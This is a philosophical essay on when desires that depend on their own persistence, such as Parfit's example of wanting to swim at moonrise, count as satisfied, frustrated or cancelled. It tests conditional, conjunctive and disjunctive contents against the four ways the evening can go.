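# When a desire that depends on one's own future desires is fulfilled, and what follows for agents whose preferences may change

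## What it means for a desire to be fulfilled

On the account that most philosophers start from, a desire is fulfilled when the thing desired comes about. Someone who wants rain gets what they want if it rains. This account works well for many desires, but it seems to go wrong for a common kind that a person has only on the understanding that they will still have it when the time comes. Wanting a swim tonight is usually like this. If the desire has gone by the evening, it is odd to say that staying at home leaves it unfulfilled, and nearly as odd to say that a swim taken for some other reason fulfils it. Philosophers have written about such desires since the 1970s but have not agreed on how to describe them. The answer matters to theories of well-being, many of which count fulfilled desires towards well-being, and to the theory of agents that can influence what they will later want.

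The swimming example comes from *Reasons and Persons*, where Derek Parfit (1984) describes wanting now to swim when the Moon later rises, but perhaps only if he still wants to swim then. He calls such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence". Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, calls the swimmer Derek. The condition is implicit because Derek, if asked in the afternoon about his plans, would just say that he wants to swim when the Moon rises, without stating the condition. Not every desire to swim is conditional in this way. Someone training for a race might want to swim tonight whether or not they feel like it by then.

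What Parfit describes can be called a "persistence-conditional desire". Such a desire has an object, which is what the person wants (for Derek, to swim at moonrise), and a condition, which must hold for the desire to apply (that he still has the desire at moonrise). A desire lapses if the person loses it before the time its object concerns.

### The standard view

Desire is a state of mind with some typical effects. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), Nora desires tea, so she tends to make herself a cup, enjoys the thought of it, and keeps thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these effects makes her state a desire. Some say that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about, others that it is to be disposed to take pleasure when it seems to be so, and others that it is for the thing to appear good. But all these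 theories have the form "for an organism to desire p is for it to ...", where p is a proposition, something that can be true or false, such as that it is raining. Everyday phrases like "wants tea" or "wants to swim" don't state the proposition in full. If Derek wants to swim at moonrise, for example, he desires that he swim at moonrise.

The standard view builds on this. Shaw (2020), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, states it in two clauses, which come to the following:

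- A desire is a relation between a person and a proposition, p.
- The desire is satisfied if p is true, and frustrated if p is not true.

"Satisfied" here means the same as "fulfilled", and neither "satisfied" nor "frustrated" refers to a feeling. As Lukas explains in *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires*, a person's desire can be satisfied or frustrated without the person feeling anything or knowing about it. A football fan's desire that her team win the World Cup is satisfied when the team wins, even if the news can't reach her.

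Two further consequences will matter for Derek. First, if every proposition is either true or false, then every desire is either satisfied or frustrated. Second, under the second clause, whether a desire is satisfied depends only on whether p is true, not on how long the desire lasts, so the view applies equally to a desire somebody had for ten minutes last spring and to one they have now.

Some critics object to the view for reasons unrelated to lapsed desires. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, call it the Satisfaction-is-Truth Principle and, as Farokhi Kakesh reports, argue against it with the case of Millie, who wants to drink milk but has no inclination to drink the only milk around, which is spoiled. They object that "Millie drinks milk" leaves out too much of what she wants. Derek's case raises a separate difficulty, which would remain even if his swim were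 described in full detail.

Fulfilment conditions matter to a leading theory of well-being, the desire-satisfaction theory, which Parfit calls the Desire-Fulfilment Theory. It holds that what is best for someone is what best fulfils their desires throughout their life. Fulfilment is good for the person and non-fulfilment bad, even if they never find out, and stronger desires count for more. Versions differ over which desires to include (the Success Theory includes only desires about one's own life), but all of them require an account of which desires are fulfilled. Suppose that in the afternoon Derek wants to swim at moonrise, but he loses interest by dusk and spends a contented evening reading. If his afternoon desire counts as frustrated, the theory must count this as a loss for him, though at moonrise he was missing nothing that he wanted. The loss is small, but people drop wishes of this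 kind every day, so a mistake about whether such desires are frustrated would add up. It would also arise before we reached the separate question of whether past desires bear on well-being at all.

### Four ways the evening can go

Two facts settle what happens to Derek's desire: whether he still has it at moonrise, and whether he swims. That gives four cases.

| Case | What happens at moonrise | Intuitive verdict on the afternoon's desire |
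|---|---|---|
| Kept and got | Derek still wants to swim, and swims | Satisfied |
| Kept and not got | Derek still wants to swim, but a storm keeps him ashore | Frustrated |
| Lapsed and got | Derek no longer wants to swim, but meets friends and ends up in the river with them | Neither |
| Lapsed and not got | Derek no longer wants to swim, and stays at home | Neither |

Most writers find these verdicts intuitive, including some who go on to explain them away. Nobody disputes them where Derek keeps the desire. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, illustrates the intuition about the evening at home with a simple example. Yetter Chappell wants an ice cream later if he still feels like one. He imagines asking his earlier self whether he wants it even if his later self does not, and answers "of course not!" So if he loses the taste for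 ice cream and has none, his earlier self has no complaint. It would also be strange to call the desire satisfied, since he had no ice cream.

Derek's evening in the river needs to be described more carefully. He might enjoy himself there, or even find on reaching the bank that he wants to swim after all, in which case it is no longer clear that his desire lapsed. The example requires that the old desire be gone and that Derek get into the water for some other reason, such as not wanting to spoil the party. Shaw uses a parallel case in which Tom wants to eat, loses the desire, and then eats anyway to avoid offending his host. Tom does in a sense want to eat at the table, as a means of being polite, but this is a new desire with a different source, and the question was about the old one.

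The verdict on the river is probably the less secure of the two. Derek is in the water that night, as he pictured in the afternoon. But he pictured a swim he would want at the time, and a swim out of politeness is a poor match for that, which counts against calling the desire satisfied. Farokhi Kakesh rejects both "neither" verdicts and holds that they look right only because "satisfied" has two senses.

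### Why "I swim" cannot be the whole content

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley turned these intuitions into an argument against the standard view in their paper "Desires" (2008). Shaw reconstructs the argument step by step, using the example of Tom and his dinner. The argument also applies to Derek, whose case is a little simpler because he wants to swim at a particular time. There is no particular time at which Tom wants to eat, but he does not merely want to eat at some time or other, so it is hard to say exactly which proposition he desires.

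The natural first guess at what Derek desires is the plain proposition "I swim", understood as being about moonrise tonight. Take the case in which the desire lapsed and he swims:

1. Derek's desire is satisfied if and only if he swims. (The standard view, with "I swim" as the content.)
2. Derek swims. (Part of the story.)
3. So Derek's desire is satisfied. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Derek's earlier desire has not been satisfied. (The intuitive verdict.)

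The last two lines contradict each other. The same thing happens if the desire lapsed and he stays at home:

1. Derek's desire is satisfied if and only if he swims, and otherwise it is frustrated. (The standard view, with the same content.)
2. Derek does not swim. (Part of the story.)
3. So Derek's desire is frustrated. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Derek's earlier desire has not been frustrated. (The intuitive verdict.)

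McDaniel and Bradley support the fourth line in both cases by appealing to what it is natural to say. They write that it is "just wrong" to call the earlier desire satisfied in the one case or frustrated in the other.

The second line only describes the case, and the third follows from the first two. So we have to reject the first line or the fourth, unless "satisfied" and "frustrated" change meaning between lines, as Shaw thinks they do. But the first line combines the standard view with a guess that the desire's content is "I swim", so a defender of the standard view can give up the guess and keep the view.

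The guess is wrong because the truth of "I swim" depends only on whether Derek swims, while the intuitive verdicts also depend on whether he kept the desire. Going down the table, the guess yields satisfied, frustrated, satisfied, frustrated. Adding detail about the swim does not help. Even if the content specifies a swim in the river, for half an hour, in warm water, with friends, Derek could have exactly that swim after losing all wish for it. To distinguish the cases where he kept the desire from those where it lapsed, the content would have to mention the desire.

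If a desire's content is a proposition that is either true or false, the desire is either satisfied or frustrated, however elaborate the content is. McDaniel and Bradley conclude that there is a third possibility, which they call being cancelled. Someone who wants to keep to two outcomes might look for a content on which Derek's quiet evening at home does not frustrate his desire, and put up with saying that it satisfies it. Or they might argue that the intuitions are about something other than satisfaction in the standard view's sense.

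### Where the problem came from

The pieces of this problem appeared over about thirty years. Stephen Schiffer's "A Paradox of Desire" (1976) dealt with appetites such as hunger and, by Shaw's account, took their content to involve a conditional proposition. Parfit named the wider class in 1984, while asking whether people who aim at their own interests must give weight to desires they no longer have. He set persistence-conditional desires aside because such a desire "can obviously be ignored once it is past", and he did not ask what their content was. Robert Gordon noticed a similar difficulty in "The Circle of Desire" (1986) but did not use it against the standard view in quite the same way.

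McDaniel and Bradley took that step in 2008, as did Shieva Kleinschmidt in the unpublished manuscript "Conditional Desires". Both works go through a series of proposed contents and look for counterexamples to each. More than a decade later, Shaw knew of no published reply on behalf of the standard view. Farokhi Kakesh's defence of it came out in 2023.

### Two ways to read "if"

The obvious way to improve on "I swim" is to try Schiffer's idea that the content of such a desire is conditional. Perhaps Derek desires that he swim if he still wants to. Philosophers have tried at least two readings of "if" here.

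Elementary logic reads "if A then B" as the material conditional, which means "either not A, or B" and is false only when A is true and B is false. In *Conditional desires*, von Fintel gives the example "If I have three cups of coffee, I will be completely wired." Read as a material conditional, this is false only if the speaker drinks the three cups and stays calm. On a day when she drinks no coffee, it is true, and "if I have three cups of coffee, I will fall asleep on the spot" is also true. It sounds absurd to call both true, which is one reason to doubt that everyday speakers mean the material conditional when they say "if". The advantage of this reading is that one can work out whether the conditional is true just by knowing whether A is true and whether B is true.

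"If I had had three cups of coffee, I would have been completely wired" is a subjunctive conditional. To judge it, one considers the possible situations most like the actual one except that the speaker drank the coffee. In these situations, she has the same body, slept as badly the night before, and has the same dull afternoon ahead of her. The conditional is true if she is wired in them. von Fintel takes this test, which goes back to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, as a starting point for "if" in general, not just for sentences with "would". Even on a day when she drinks no coffee, the test separates this sensible claim from the silly claim that three cups would have made her fall asleep on the spot, since she presumably doesn't do so in the most similar situations where she drinks them.

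When A is true, the two readings nearly agree. The actual situation is among the situations most like itself, so if A is true and B is false, both conditionals are false. When A is false, the material conditional is automatically true, whether or not B is true, while the subjunctive one depends on what would have happened had A been true. In Derek's case, A is "I still want to swim at moonrise", which is false only in the two problem cases, the river with friends and the evening at home. On the material reading, "if I still want to swim, I swim" is true on both evenings simply because he no longer wants to swim. On the subjunctive reading, its truth depends on what he would have done had he still wanted to swim, and so on things like whether a storm would have kept him ashore.

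## Recognising a desire that depends on a future desire

Whether a desire depends on its own survival isn't always clear from its wording. "I want to swim tonight" and "I want to be a poet" have the same form, and neither mentions a condition, but Parfit thought only the desire to swim was conditional in this way.

### Parfit's contrast

Parfit compares the swim with several desires that people hold whether or not they expect them to last. In one example, he meets a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions and her hopes and fears about them. He comes to want strongly that she succeed, even if she does so after his desire has faded, as he knows it will, and though he knows that they will never meet again. In another example, from his own life, he most wanted to be a poet from the age of seven until he was twenty-four. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a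 poet even if he later stopped wanting it.

He finds the clearest examples in what people want to happen after their deaths. Take a woman who expects no afterlife and wants her estate to go to charity. She believes she will have no desires when the money is paid, so her desire can't be conditional on her still wanting this then. Even if people can want things on conditions they are sure will fail, a desire like that wouldn't lead her to do anything, and people with wishes like hers write wills.

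Parfit also suggests why so many everyday desires are conditional. We expect their fulfilment to satisfy us, or their non-fulfilment to distress us. Once Derek has stopped wanting to swim, swimming won't satisfy him in this way and staying at home won't distress him, so it is natural for him to want to swim only if the desire lasts. This explains only a tendency. When Parfit longed as a boy to be a poet, he presumably expected to be pleased if he became one, yet his desire was unconditional.

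A better way to sort cases is to ask the person whether they want the thing even if they later stop wanting it. Parfit imagines having worked for fifty years to save Venice, and answers that he wants the city saved even if he later ceases to care. Yetter Chappell asked his earlier self the same question about the ice cream, and the answer was no. Some people will have no settled answer, and then it may be unclear what kind of desire they have.

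The question has to be whether the person would lose the desire, because people will say no to many other questions of the form "would you want it even if ...?" Derek wouldn't go swimming if a friend fell ill that evening, but it doesn't follow that he wanted to swim only on condition that his friends stayed well. *Desires with Presuppositions* makes this point against McDaniel and Bradley, who had suggested that an ordinary desire for Bob to be happy is conditional on Bob's happiness not having terrible consequences, such as a billion deaths. Yetter Chappell replies that he would still want Bob to be happy, and would still be sorry that he wasn't, but would want even more to avoid the deaths. He would still have the desire, but it would be outweighed. Bradley, commenting under the post, agreed that this described the example better. So if Derek spends the evening at the hospital and part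 of him still wishes he were in the river, he still has his desire to swim, and it is unfulfilled.

### Four desires that sound alike

When Derek talks about swimming tonight and what he will feel like by then, he could be expressing any of four desires. The differences between them become clear if he no longer has any wish to swim by moonrise.

| Kind of desire | Derek's version | If he no longer wants to swim at moonrise |
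|---|---|---|
| Conditional on its own persistence | To swim tonight, if he still wants to | The condition fails |
| Conditional on some other fact | To swim tonight, if the river is clean | The condition still holds if the river is clean |
| About his own later desires | To still want to swim tonight | The desire is frustrated |
| Formed because he expects a later desire | To have his towel with him tonight, since he expects to want a swim | The desire is satisfied if he has the towel |

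A desire conditional on some other fact has the same structure as a persistence-conditional one. Yetter Chappell's example is a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas, which presupposes that Santa exists. It is easy to mistake other desires for conditional ones. Someone in a class, Yetter Chappell mentions, suggested a desire for tea on condition that there is sugar. He thinks this is more plausibly a desire for tea and sugar together, because someone who gets tea without sugar misses part of what they wanted. His test is whether going without is in some way bad from the point of view of the person with the desire. Derek spends a contented evening with his book and misses nothing, which suggests that wanting to swim at moonrise was a condition of his desire and not part of what he desired.

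People also have desires about their desires. Sayre-McCord and Smith (2014), in *Desires…and Beliefs…of One's Own*, describe Harry Frankfurt's influential account, on which a desire is a person's own if she has a higher-order desire about it. A smoker may want to lose his craving, and someone who has given up running may want to want to run again. Each of them wants to have or lack a certain desire later, whereas Derek needn't care whether his wish to swim lasts until the evening.

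One can also want one's later desires to be met, whatever they turn out to be. A young man might save money for this reason without having anything particular in mind. This is close to Derek's desire, since both are about getting what one will want. But if by moonrise Derek would rather play chess, a game would satisfy a general desire to get whatever he wants tonight, but not his desire to swim.

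The last kind is the hardest to tell apart from Derek's. Another of Yetter Chappell's posts, *Structures of Dynamic Desire* (2009), discusses someone who wants to try an exotic fruit, expecting it to taste novel and pleasant. If she wants the fruit merely as a means to a new taste, another fruit would do as well. If she wants both to eat this fruit and for it to taste good, a dull fruit thwarts her desire. If she wants to eat it on condition that it tastes good, a dull fruit cancels the desire. But if the expectation only causes her to want the fruit, eating it fulfils her desire however dull it tastes, though the disappointment may put her off that fruit for good.

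A commenter on the post gave the example of wanting a peach because he expects to have no more for months. Yetter Chappell asks him to suppose that he eats it and learns some days later that peaches are plentiful. It would be strange to say that he hadn't got what he wanted, so Yetter Chappell thinks the belief caused the desire but was never a condition of it. The commenter was not fully persuaded, and thought such a desire might be fulfilled in one way and unfulfilled in another, since he got the peach but not his last peach for a while.

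The same distinction applies to beliefs about what one will want. Suppose that in the afternoon Derek wants to swim at moonrise because he expects that he will want to swim then. The expectation may only cause his desire, or the desire may be conditional on his wanting to swim at moonrise. Either way, he will probably lose the desire if he stops expecting to want to swim. The difference appears only if the expectation is false and he doesn't find out in time. If he ends up in the river with friends at moonrise without wanting to be there, his afternoon desire is satisfied if the expectation only caused it, but if the desire was conditional on his wanting to swim then, its condition has failed.

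Dependence on beliefs about the future can't be what makes a desire persistence-conditional, because it is too common. *(Counter)factual Want Ascriptions and Conditional Belief* (2022) proposes that to want something is to prefer what one believes will happen if one gets it to what one believes will happen if one doesn't. If that is right, almost any desire about tonight depends on beliefs about tonight, often including beliefs about one's own later moods. The woman making her will relies on such a belief too, that the charity will spend the money well, and she might change her will if she stopped believing it.

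### What the "if" attaches to

The sentence "I want to swim if I still want to" is also ambiguous, because "if" with "want" can either predict a desire or report one the speaker already has. "If I have three cups of coffee, I will want to work all night", an example from von Fintel, predicts a desire. "If I become a zombie, I want you to shoot me", which he takes from the linguist Robert Pasternak, reports what the speaker wants now, not what she will want as a zombie. Linguists call this a difference in scope, which is how much of the sentence the "if" governs. It governs the wanting in the coffee sentence, but only what is wanted in the zombie sentence.

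One of the two readings can be true while the other is false. Suppose a student on her way to a lecture says, "If I have an objection at the end, I want to raise it." She may sincerely want this now, while knowing that she is shy and will then want only to leave. What she says is true as a report of her present attitude but false as a prediction. The same sentence could be false as a report and true as a prediction if said by a student who loses his temper easily. He may want now to keep quiet whatever happens, but know that an objection would make him want to interrupt the speaker.

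Intentions can be conditional too, including on what is likely. Lennertz (2021), in *Probabilistic Antecedents and Conditional Attitudes*, considers someone who intends to go to a baseball game if it is likely that Kershaw pitches. Similarly, Derek might want to pack his towel if he is likely to want a swim. This condition differs from his still wanting to swim, because it can hold in the afternoon even if the desire has gone by moonrise.

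A statement of a persistence-conditional desire is trivial if we read it as a prediction. "If I still want to swim at moonrise, I will want to swim at moonrise" is true of Derek, and without "still" it is just as true of someone who hates water. So if Derek is telling us anything about himself, he must be reporting an attitude he has in the afternoon.

That leaves two ways to understand the attitude. On the first, the person wants a conditional statement to be true. Somebody who installs a lamp in a cupboard wants it to be true that the light goes on if the door opens. But this doesn't fit every conditional desire. In another of von Fintel's examples, a football fan wants Borussia Dortmund to win the Champions League, and wants Barcelona to win if Dortmund don't. Her desire about Barcelona can't just be a desire that one of the two wins. Dortmund win in all the outcomes she likes best, so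 in all of those it is also true that either Dortmund or Real Madrid wins, although she may detest Real Madrid. To find her preference for Barcelona, we have to set aside the outcomes in which Dortmund win and compare the others. This is the second way to understand the attitude, which von Fintel calls the restricted reading. On this reading, among the evenings on which Derek still wants to swim, he prefers the ones on which he swims.

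However, a preference of this kind isn't enough for a desire. Yetter Chappell points out that if you are stuck with a craving for chocolate, it is better to have some than not. Someone who doesn't want chocolate can agree, and it would be odd to say that they want it even conditionally. Yetter Chappell asked what more a desire requires, and Bradley answered that a desire is "warmer" than a preference, more like an urge. This is vague, but it marks a real difference between Derek, who already wants to swim, and someone who merely grants that people who want to swim are better off swimming.

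### Is everything wanted only if wanted?

Shaw doubts that Parfit's contrast is as clear as his examples make it look. If a persistence-conditional desire is defined as a desire for something that the person wants only in so far as they still have the desire, then every desire is persistence-conditional. This includes the desire of the woman making her will, since if she didn't want her estate to go to charity, its going to charity wouldn't be something she wanted.

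Gregory Klass, writing about contract law, raises a similar worry about intentions. Perhaps all intentions have innumerable unstated conditions. If so, someone who says "I intend to do it if C" may have the same kind of intention as someone who says "I intend to do it", and only describe it more fully.

Shaw's objection defeats the definition, but the difference between Derek and the young Parfit remains. A thing is wanted only if someone wants it, but that doesn't determine how a person who has a desire now regards a future in which they have lost it. The young Parfit wanted to be a poet even in such a future, whereas Derek doesn't want to swim in one. Klass's unstated conditions are less of a threat if Yetter Chappell is right about outweighing. On that view, Derek wouldn't swim in a flood because he would want more strongly not to drown, so his desire to swim needs no unstated condition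 about floods.

Shaw suggests that the contrast is about reasons for action: a persistence-conditional desire gives a reason to bring about its object only while the person has it, whereas other desires can go on giving reasons afterwards. Once Derek no longer finds the swim appealing, neither he nor anyone else has a reason to make sure that he swims. But if Alice wanted David Bowie's "Heroes" played at her funeral, her executor has some reason to have it played, even though she no longer has any desires. Shaw thinks this is plausibly what Parfit meant, since Parfit says that a persistence-conditional desire can be ignored once it is past. This reading also fits Shaw's wider argument, because if the contrast is about reasons, it is not clear that we need complicated contents, or an alternative to the standard view, to explain it.

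This is a doubtful reading of Parfit. He says that his desire to be a poet was unconditional, then asks whether it gives him a reason to write poems now, when he no longer wants to. He thinks most of us would find it hard to believe that it does. If "unconditional" meant that the desire still gives a reason once it is past, he would already have answered his question. He seems instead to use the condition to explain why some past desires can be ignored.

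A past desire can also stop giving reasons because it rested on a mistake. In another of Shaw's examples, Tom wants "Heroes" played at Alice's funeral but loses the desire when he learns that she hated Bowie. His old desire no longer seems to give anyone a reason to play the song, because he was wrong about Alice. He needn't have wanted it played only if he went on wanting it, yet the reasons-based reading would put his desire in the same class as Derek's. That reading also assumes that desires give reasons, which some philosophers deny. If they are right, neither Derek's desire nor the young Parfit's ever gave a reason, but the two would still differ in what they wanted for a future without the desire.

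The reasons-based reading therefore doesn't replace Parfit's distinction, though it is a fair guide to what an executor should do. It also doesn't solve the original problem, because even if nobody has a reason to get Derek into the river, we still don't know whether a swim there would fulfil his afternoon desire.

### What counts as still having the desire

A theory that has to cover every evening must specify what "still wanting to swim" means, although Derek can leave it vague. The exact meaning matters on at least three kinds of evening.

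The desire may weaken. Suppose that at four o'clock Derek longs to swim, but by moonrise he is only mildly inclined to. It seems simplest to say that any remaining desire is enough to meet the condition, and to treat its strength as a separate matter. If the desire had to be as strong as it was, any slight dip would make the condition fail. If it had to be stronger than whatever competes with it, Derek's evening at the hospital would count as a lapse, even though his desire was only outweighed. We still need to say when a fading desire has gone. Shaw suggests, for appetites like hunger, that the desire ends when its object is no longer a goal that influences what the person is doing or planning. By that standard, Derek still has his desire if it makes him think about fetching his towel, but not if it makes no difference to his plans.

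The desire may also lapse and return. Shaw mentions a hunger that a snack quells until it resurfaces. Derek might eat a heavy dinner and be unable to face the river, then want to swim again by moonrise, and swim. This is a case of kept and got if the condition is that he wants to swim at moonrise, but the condition fails if it requires him to have wanted to swim without a break, even though he has the evening he pictured. The first condition seems right for Derek, since he would hardly have said in the afternoon that a spell of indigestion would make the swim pointless. An unbroken desire matters more to someone who wants a tattoo next year if she still wants it then. She may be waiting to find out whether the desire is stable, and going off the idea for six months would show her that it isn't.

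Finally, a similar desire may take its place. Suppose that on a hot afternoon Derek wants to swim because he likes the shock of cold water. By moonrise the day has cooled and the shock no longer appeals to him, but he now wants to swim because he likes the moonlight on the river. Does he still have the desire? Shaw points out that a phrase like "Derek's desire" can refer to what Derek desires or to his state of mind. What he desires is the same, at least if we describe it simply as swimming, but a new state of mind has arguably replaced the old one.

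If the condition requires the very same state of mind, we need a way of telling when one desire has ended and another has begun, and a condition that refers to the desire it belongs to. If it requires only that Derek want to swim for some reason, wanting to swim out of politeness to his friends will meet it, and that didn't seem to count. A compromise is to require that he want the swim for what it would be like, and not merely as a means to something else. Wanting to swim out of politeness would then fail the condition, while wanting to swim because of the moonlight would meet it. Whether the moonlit swim should count depends on how much the cold water mattered to him in the afternoon.

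## Building the condition into the content with "and", "or" and "if"

The object of Derek's desire is that he swims at moonrise (p), and the condition is that he still wants to swim then (D). Since the content "I swim" includes only p, the obvious repair is to add D to the content and join it to p with "and", "or", "if" or "only if". The desire would still have a single proposition as its content, as the standard view requires.

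We can test each of these contents by checking whether it is true in each of the four cases and comparing the results with the intuitive verdicts: satisfied, frustrated, neither, neither. The test works however we settle the hard cases about what counts as "still wanting to", so long as on any given evening Derek either still wants to swim or doesn't.

### "Only if"

Parfit's wording suggests "only if". He says he may want to swim at moonrise only if, when the Moon rises, he still wants to. Farokhi Kakesh restates the example in nearly the same words but drops the "may", which allows for people who want to swim regardless. The "only if" could apply to either the wanting or the swimming.

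Suppose the condition applies to the wanting itself. Then Derek has the desire to swim in the afternoon only if he will still have it at moonrise. If he won't, he has no afternoon desire that could be satisfied or frustrated. This matches the intuitive verdicts in all four cases, and the content of the desire can again be "I swim".

But in the afternoon Derek plainly does want to swim. At four o'clock he is looking for his towel, turning down an invitation to dinner and imagining the cold water. On any of the usual theories these are signs of the desire, and they are all there before anyone knows how he will feel at moonrise. Imagine two afternoons that are alike in every detail. After one he is still keen at moonrise, and after the other a heavy meal puts him off. If the "only if" governs the wanting, Derek wanted to swim on the first afternoon but not on the second, although he thought,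 felt and did the same things on both. It would also follow that he never loses a desire to swim, because on the evenings when he seems to have lost it he never had it.

Some facts about an afternoon do depend on what happens later. Whether Derek's sandwich at one o'clock was his last meal before a swim depends on whether he goes swimming. If wanting depended on later events in the same way, we would need another word for the state of mind that sent him looking for his towel, and we would have the same question about when that state is fulfilled.

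Parfit probably didn't mean this. He describes the desire as conditional on its own persistence, and a desire can persist only if the person already has it. *Desires with Presuppositions* reports that McDaniel and Bradley avoid the problem by applying the condition to the desire's "applicability". On their view, Derek has the desire all afternoon, and what happens by moonrise determines only whether it applies. But they need a second proposition to say this, so they have given up the standard view.

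Now suppose that the "only if" governs the swimming, so that the content of Derek's desire is "I swim only if I still want to". This is false only if he swims without wanting to, for example out of politeness. His desire is therefore satisfied if he keeps it and swims, if he loses interest and stays at home, and also if he keeps it but a storm prevents him from swimming. Everyone agrees that the storm frustrates Derek's desire, so this can't be its content. The content would suit someone who only wanted to avoid swimming unwillingly, since he could satisfy the desire by never swimming at all.

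### "And"

The next candidate is "I still want to swim, and I swim". This is true only if Derek keeps the desire and swims. In the other three cases it is false, so his desire is frustrated.

The conjunction correctly states when the desire is satisfied. Farokhi Kakesh reports that, according to critics of the standard view, a desire like Derek's is satisfied only if its object comes about and the desire lasts until then. The conjunction requires just these two things. But on the standard view every desire that isn't satisfied is frustrated, so Derek's desire is frustrated whenever he loses it. His contented evening with a book is therefore a problem for the conjunction, as it was for "I swim".

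A person who wants two things together misses something if they get only one, like the tea drinker who wanted sugar and gets none. Derek, reading at home, isn't missing his former wish to swim. A principle from the philosopher Berit Brogaard leads to the same conclusion. Under this principle, someone who wants something also wants whatever is an "obviously relevant and necessary consequence" of it. Farokhi Kakesh uses it in discussing Jamie, who wants a Persian rug for his living room and so also wants a Persian rug. "I still want to swim" is an obvious consequence of "I still want to swim, and I swim", so if Derek wants the conjunction to be true, he wants to go on wanting to swim. But he needn't care whether he goes on wanting to swim.

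The principle is doubtful as it stands. Someone who wants to recover from flu doesn't want to have flu, although nobody can recover from an illness they don't have. But having flu is background to what this person wants, not part of it. Derek's still wanting to swim seems to be background too, so it's a mistake to include it in what he wants, as the conjunction does.

Some desires do have this form. A guest who refuses cake at five because there is a banquet at eight wants to eat the banquet with a good appetite. She may take some trouble to protect her appetite, and if she loses it, she has missed something. A couple may want to be together in forty years and to still want that then. If one of them stays only out of duty, they haven't got what they hoped for. Derek takes no trouble to preserve his wish to swim, and if it fades, he has nothing to regret.

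### "If"

A conditional content has had more support. Shaw lists Schiffer, and Ingmar Persson in *The Retreat of Reason* (2005), among those who think the content of such desires involves a conditional proposition. According to Shaw, it is open which reading of "if" they intend. The simplest is the material conditional, on which "if I still want to swim, I swim" is false only if Derek still wants to swim but doesn't.

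With this content, Derek's desire is satisfied if he keeps it and swims, frustrated if he keeps it and doesn't swim, and satisfied if it lapses, whether or not he swims. So the material conditional gives the right conditions for frustration, just as the conjunction did for satisfaction. Derek's evening with a book no longer counts as a loss to him, which helps the desire-satisfaction theory.

However, the evening with a book now counts as a success, and so does anything else that rids Derek of his desire. Shaw mentions a pill that erases desires, an example from Gordon and from William Lycan's "Desire Considered as a Propositional Attitude" (2012). Shaw uses it to show that a hungry person's desire to eat isn't satisfied, in one everyday sense, merely because it has ended. The pill is also a counterexample to the material conditional. Suppose someone slips it into Derek's tea at four o'clock,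 and it removes his wish to swim for the rest of the night. Then "if I still want to swim at moonrise, I swim" is certain to be true. If that is what Derek desired, his desire will be satisfied even if he spends the whole night on the sofa.

Wittgenstein made a similar joke about Bertrand Russell, who seemed to assume that a desire is for whatever ends it. By that reasoning, as Shaw quotes him, if Wittgenstein wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, he had wanted the punch all along. The material conditional implies that a punch that stopped Derek wanting to swim would satisfy his desire as fully as a swim would, though not that he wanted the punch. A fatal accident at five o'clock would also satisfy it, because he would no longer want to swim.

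A defender could reply that "satisfied" sounds wrong here only because we expect it to mean more than it does. Suppose a friend promises to drive Derek to the river if he still wants to go. If he no longer wants to go and she stays home, she hasn't broken her promise, and perhaps "satisfied" need mean no more than that. But we could just as naturally say that she never had to keep the promise, which is closer to "neither" than to "satisfied".

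The reply also leaves a difficulty that does not depend on the word "satisfied". People are usually pleased to learn that something they desire is going to happen, and some philosophers think that desire consists in this. Suppose that Derek learns at four o'clock that he will have lost all interest in swimming by moonrise. If he desires that the material conditional be true, he has just learned that he will get what he desires, and he ought to be as pleased as if he had learned that he would certainly swim. But he would much more likely shrug or be slightly disappointed.

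His friend would be pleased, though. She has had a long day, but she has promised to drive him if he still wants to go, and she wants to keep her word. So she wants it to be true that if Derek still wants to swim, he swims. If he calls to say he no longer wants to, she has everything she wanted from the evening. The material conditional describes her desire well, but Derek's desire is different.

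Even if we suppose that Derek doesn't care whether his wish to swim lasts, the news that he will lose it doesn't strike him as an easy success, as it should. Some people do enjoy looking forward to things and are sorry when they stop. But on our supposition, Derek's lack of pleasure can't be explained by a further desire to go on wanting the swim.

### A desire that refers to itself

Another version of the proposal makes a desire's content refer to the desire itself. It comes from a separate puzzle about Tom, who wants to eat but not at any particular time. Shaw, who refers to Schiffer for the idea, suggests that Tom's desire might be to eat "so long as one still has this desire", so that the relevant period is set by how long the desire lasts.

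The phrase "so long as" can mean either "while" or "provided that". If Tom wants to eat while he still has the desire, then losing his appetite before dinner frustrates his desire, as it would with "and". If he wants it to be true that he eats provided he still has the desire, then losing his appetite satisfies his desire, as it would with the material conditional. So the self-reference helps specify the time of the meal but doesn't help with cases where the desire lapses.

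A desire's content can mention the desire itself, although this may also look circular. In Derek's case, D would be both part of the content of a desire and the claim that he still has that desire. Whether he still has it depends on his state of mind at moonrise, not on whether its content is true, so D is either true or false, as the test requires.

### "Or"

Another way to allow for the loss of the desire is to list it as an alternative, so that Derek desires that either he no longer wants to swim or he swims. This disjunction is equivalent to the material conditional, since both are false only if he still wants to swim and doesn't. Desires with these two contents are therefore satisfied in the same cases, and the pill in Derek's tea satisfies the disjunctive desire too.

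Shaw's survey of the contents philosophers have proposed includes conditional ones but no separate disjunctive one. Someone who thinks disjunctive contents differ from conditional ones could mean one of two things.

They might mean that a person with the disjunctive desire thinks of it as a choice between two welcome outcomes. A dieter who is tired of being hungry may want either to eat or to stop being hungry, and not mind which, so she would be delighted with a pill that took away her appetite. But this makes it even clearer that the disjunction doesn't describe Derek, who doesn't think of losing interest in the river as one of two ways to get what he wants.

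Or they might mean "or" in its exclusive sense, so that either Derek no longer wants to swim or he swims, but not both. Unlike the material conditional, this is false on the night when he has lost the desire and swims anyway. It is equivalent to "I swim if and only if I still want to".

### "If and only if"

With "if and only if", Derek's desire is satisfied if he keeps it and swims, or loses it and stays at home. It is frustrated if he keeps it and doesn't swim, or loses it and swims anyway. In *If p then p*, Mandelkern defines this biconditional as two material conditionals joined by "and", one in each direction. For Derek, they are "if I still want to, I swim" and "I swim only if I still want to", the second of which rules out swimming on nights when he doesn't want to.

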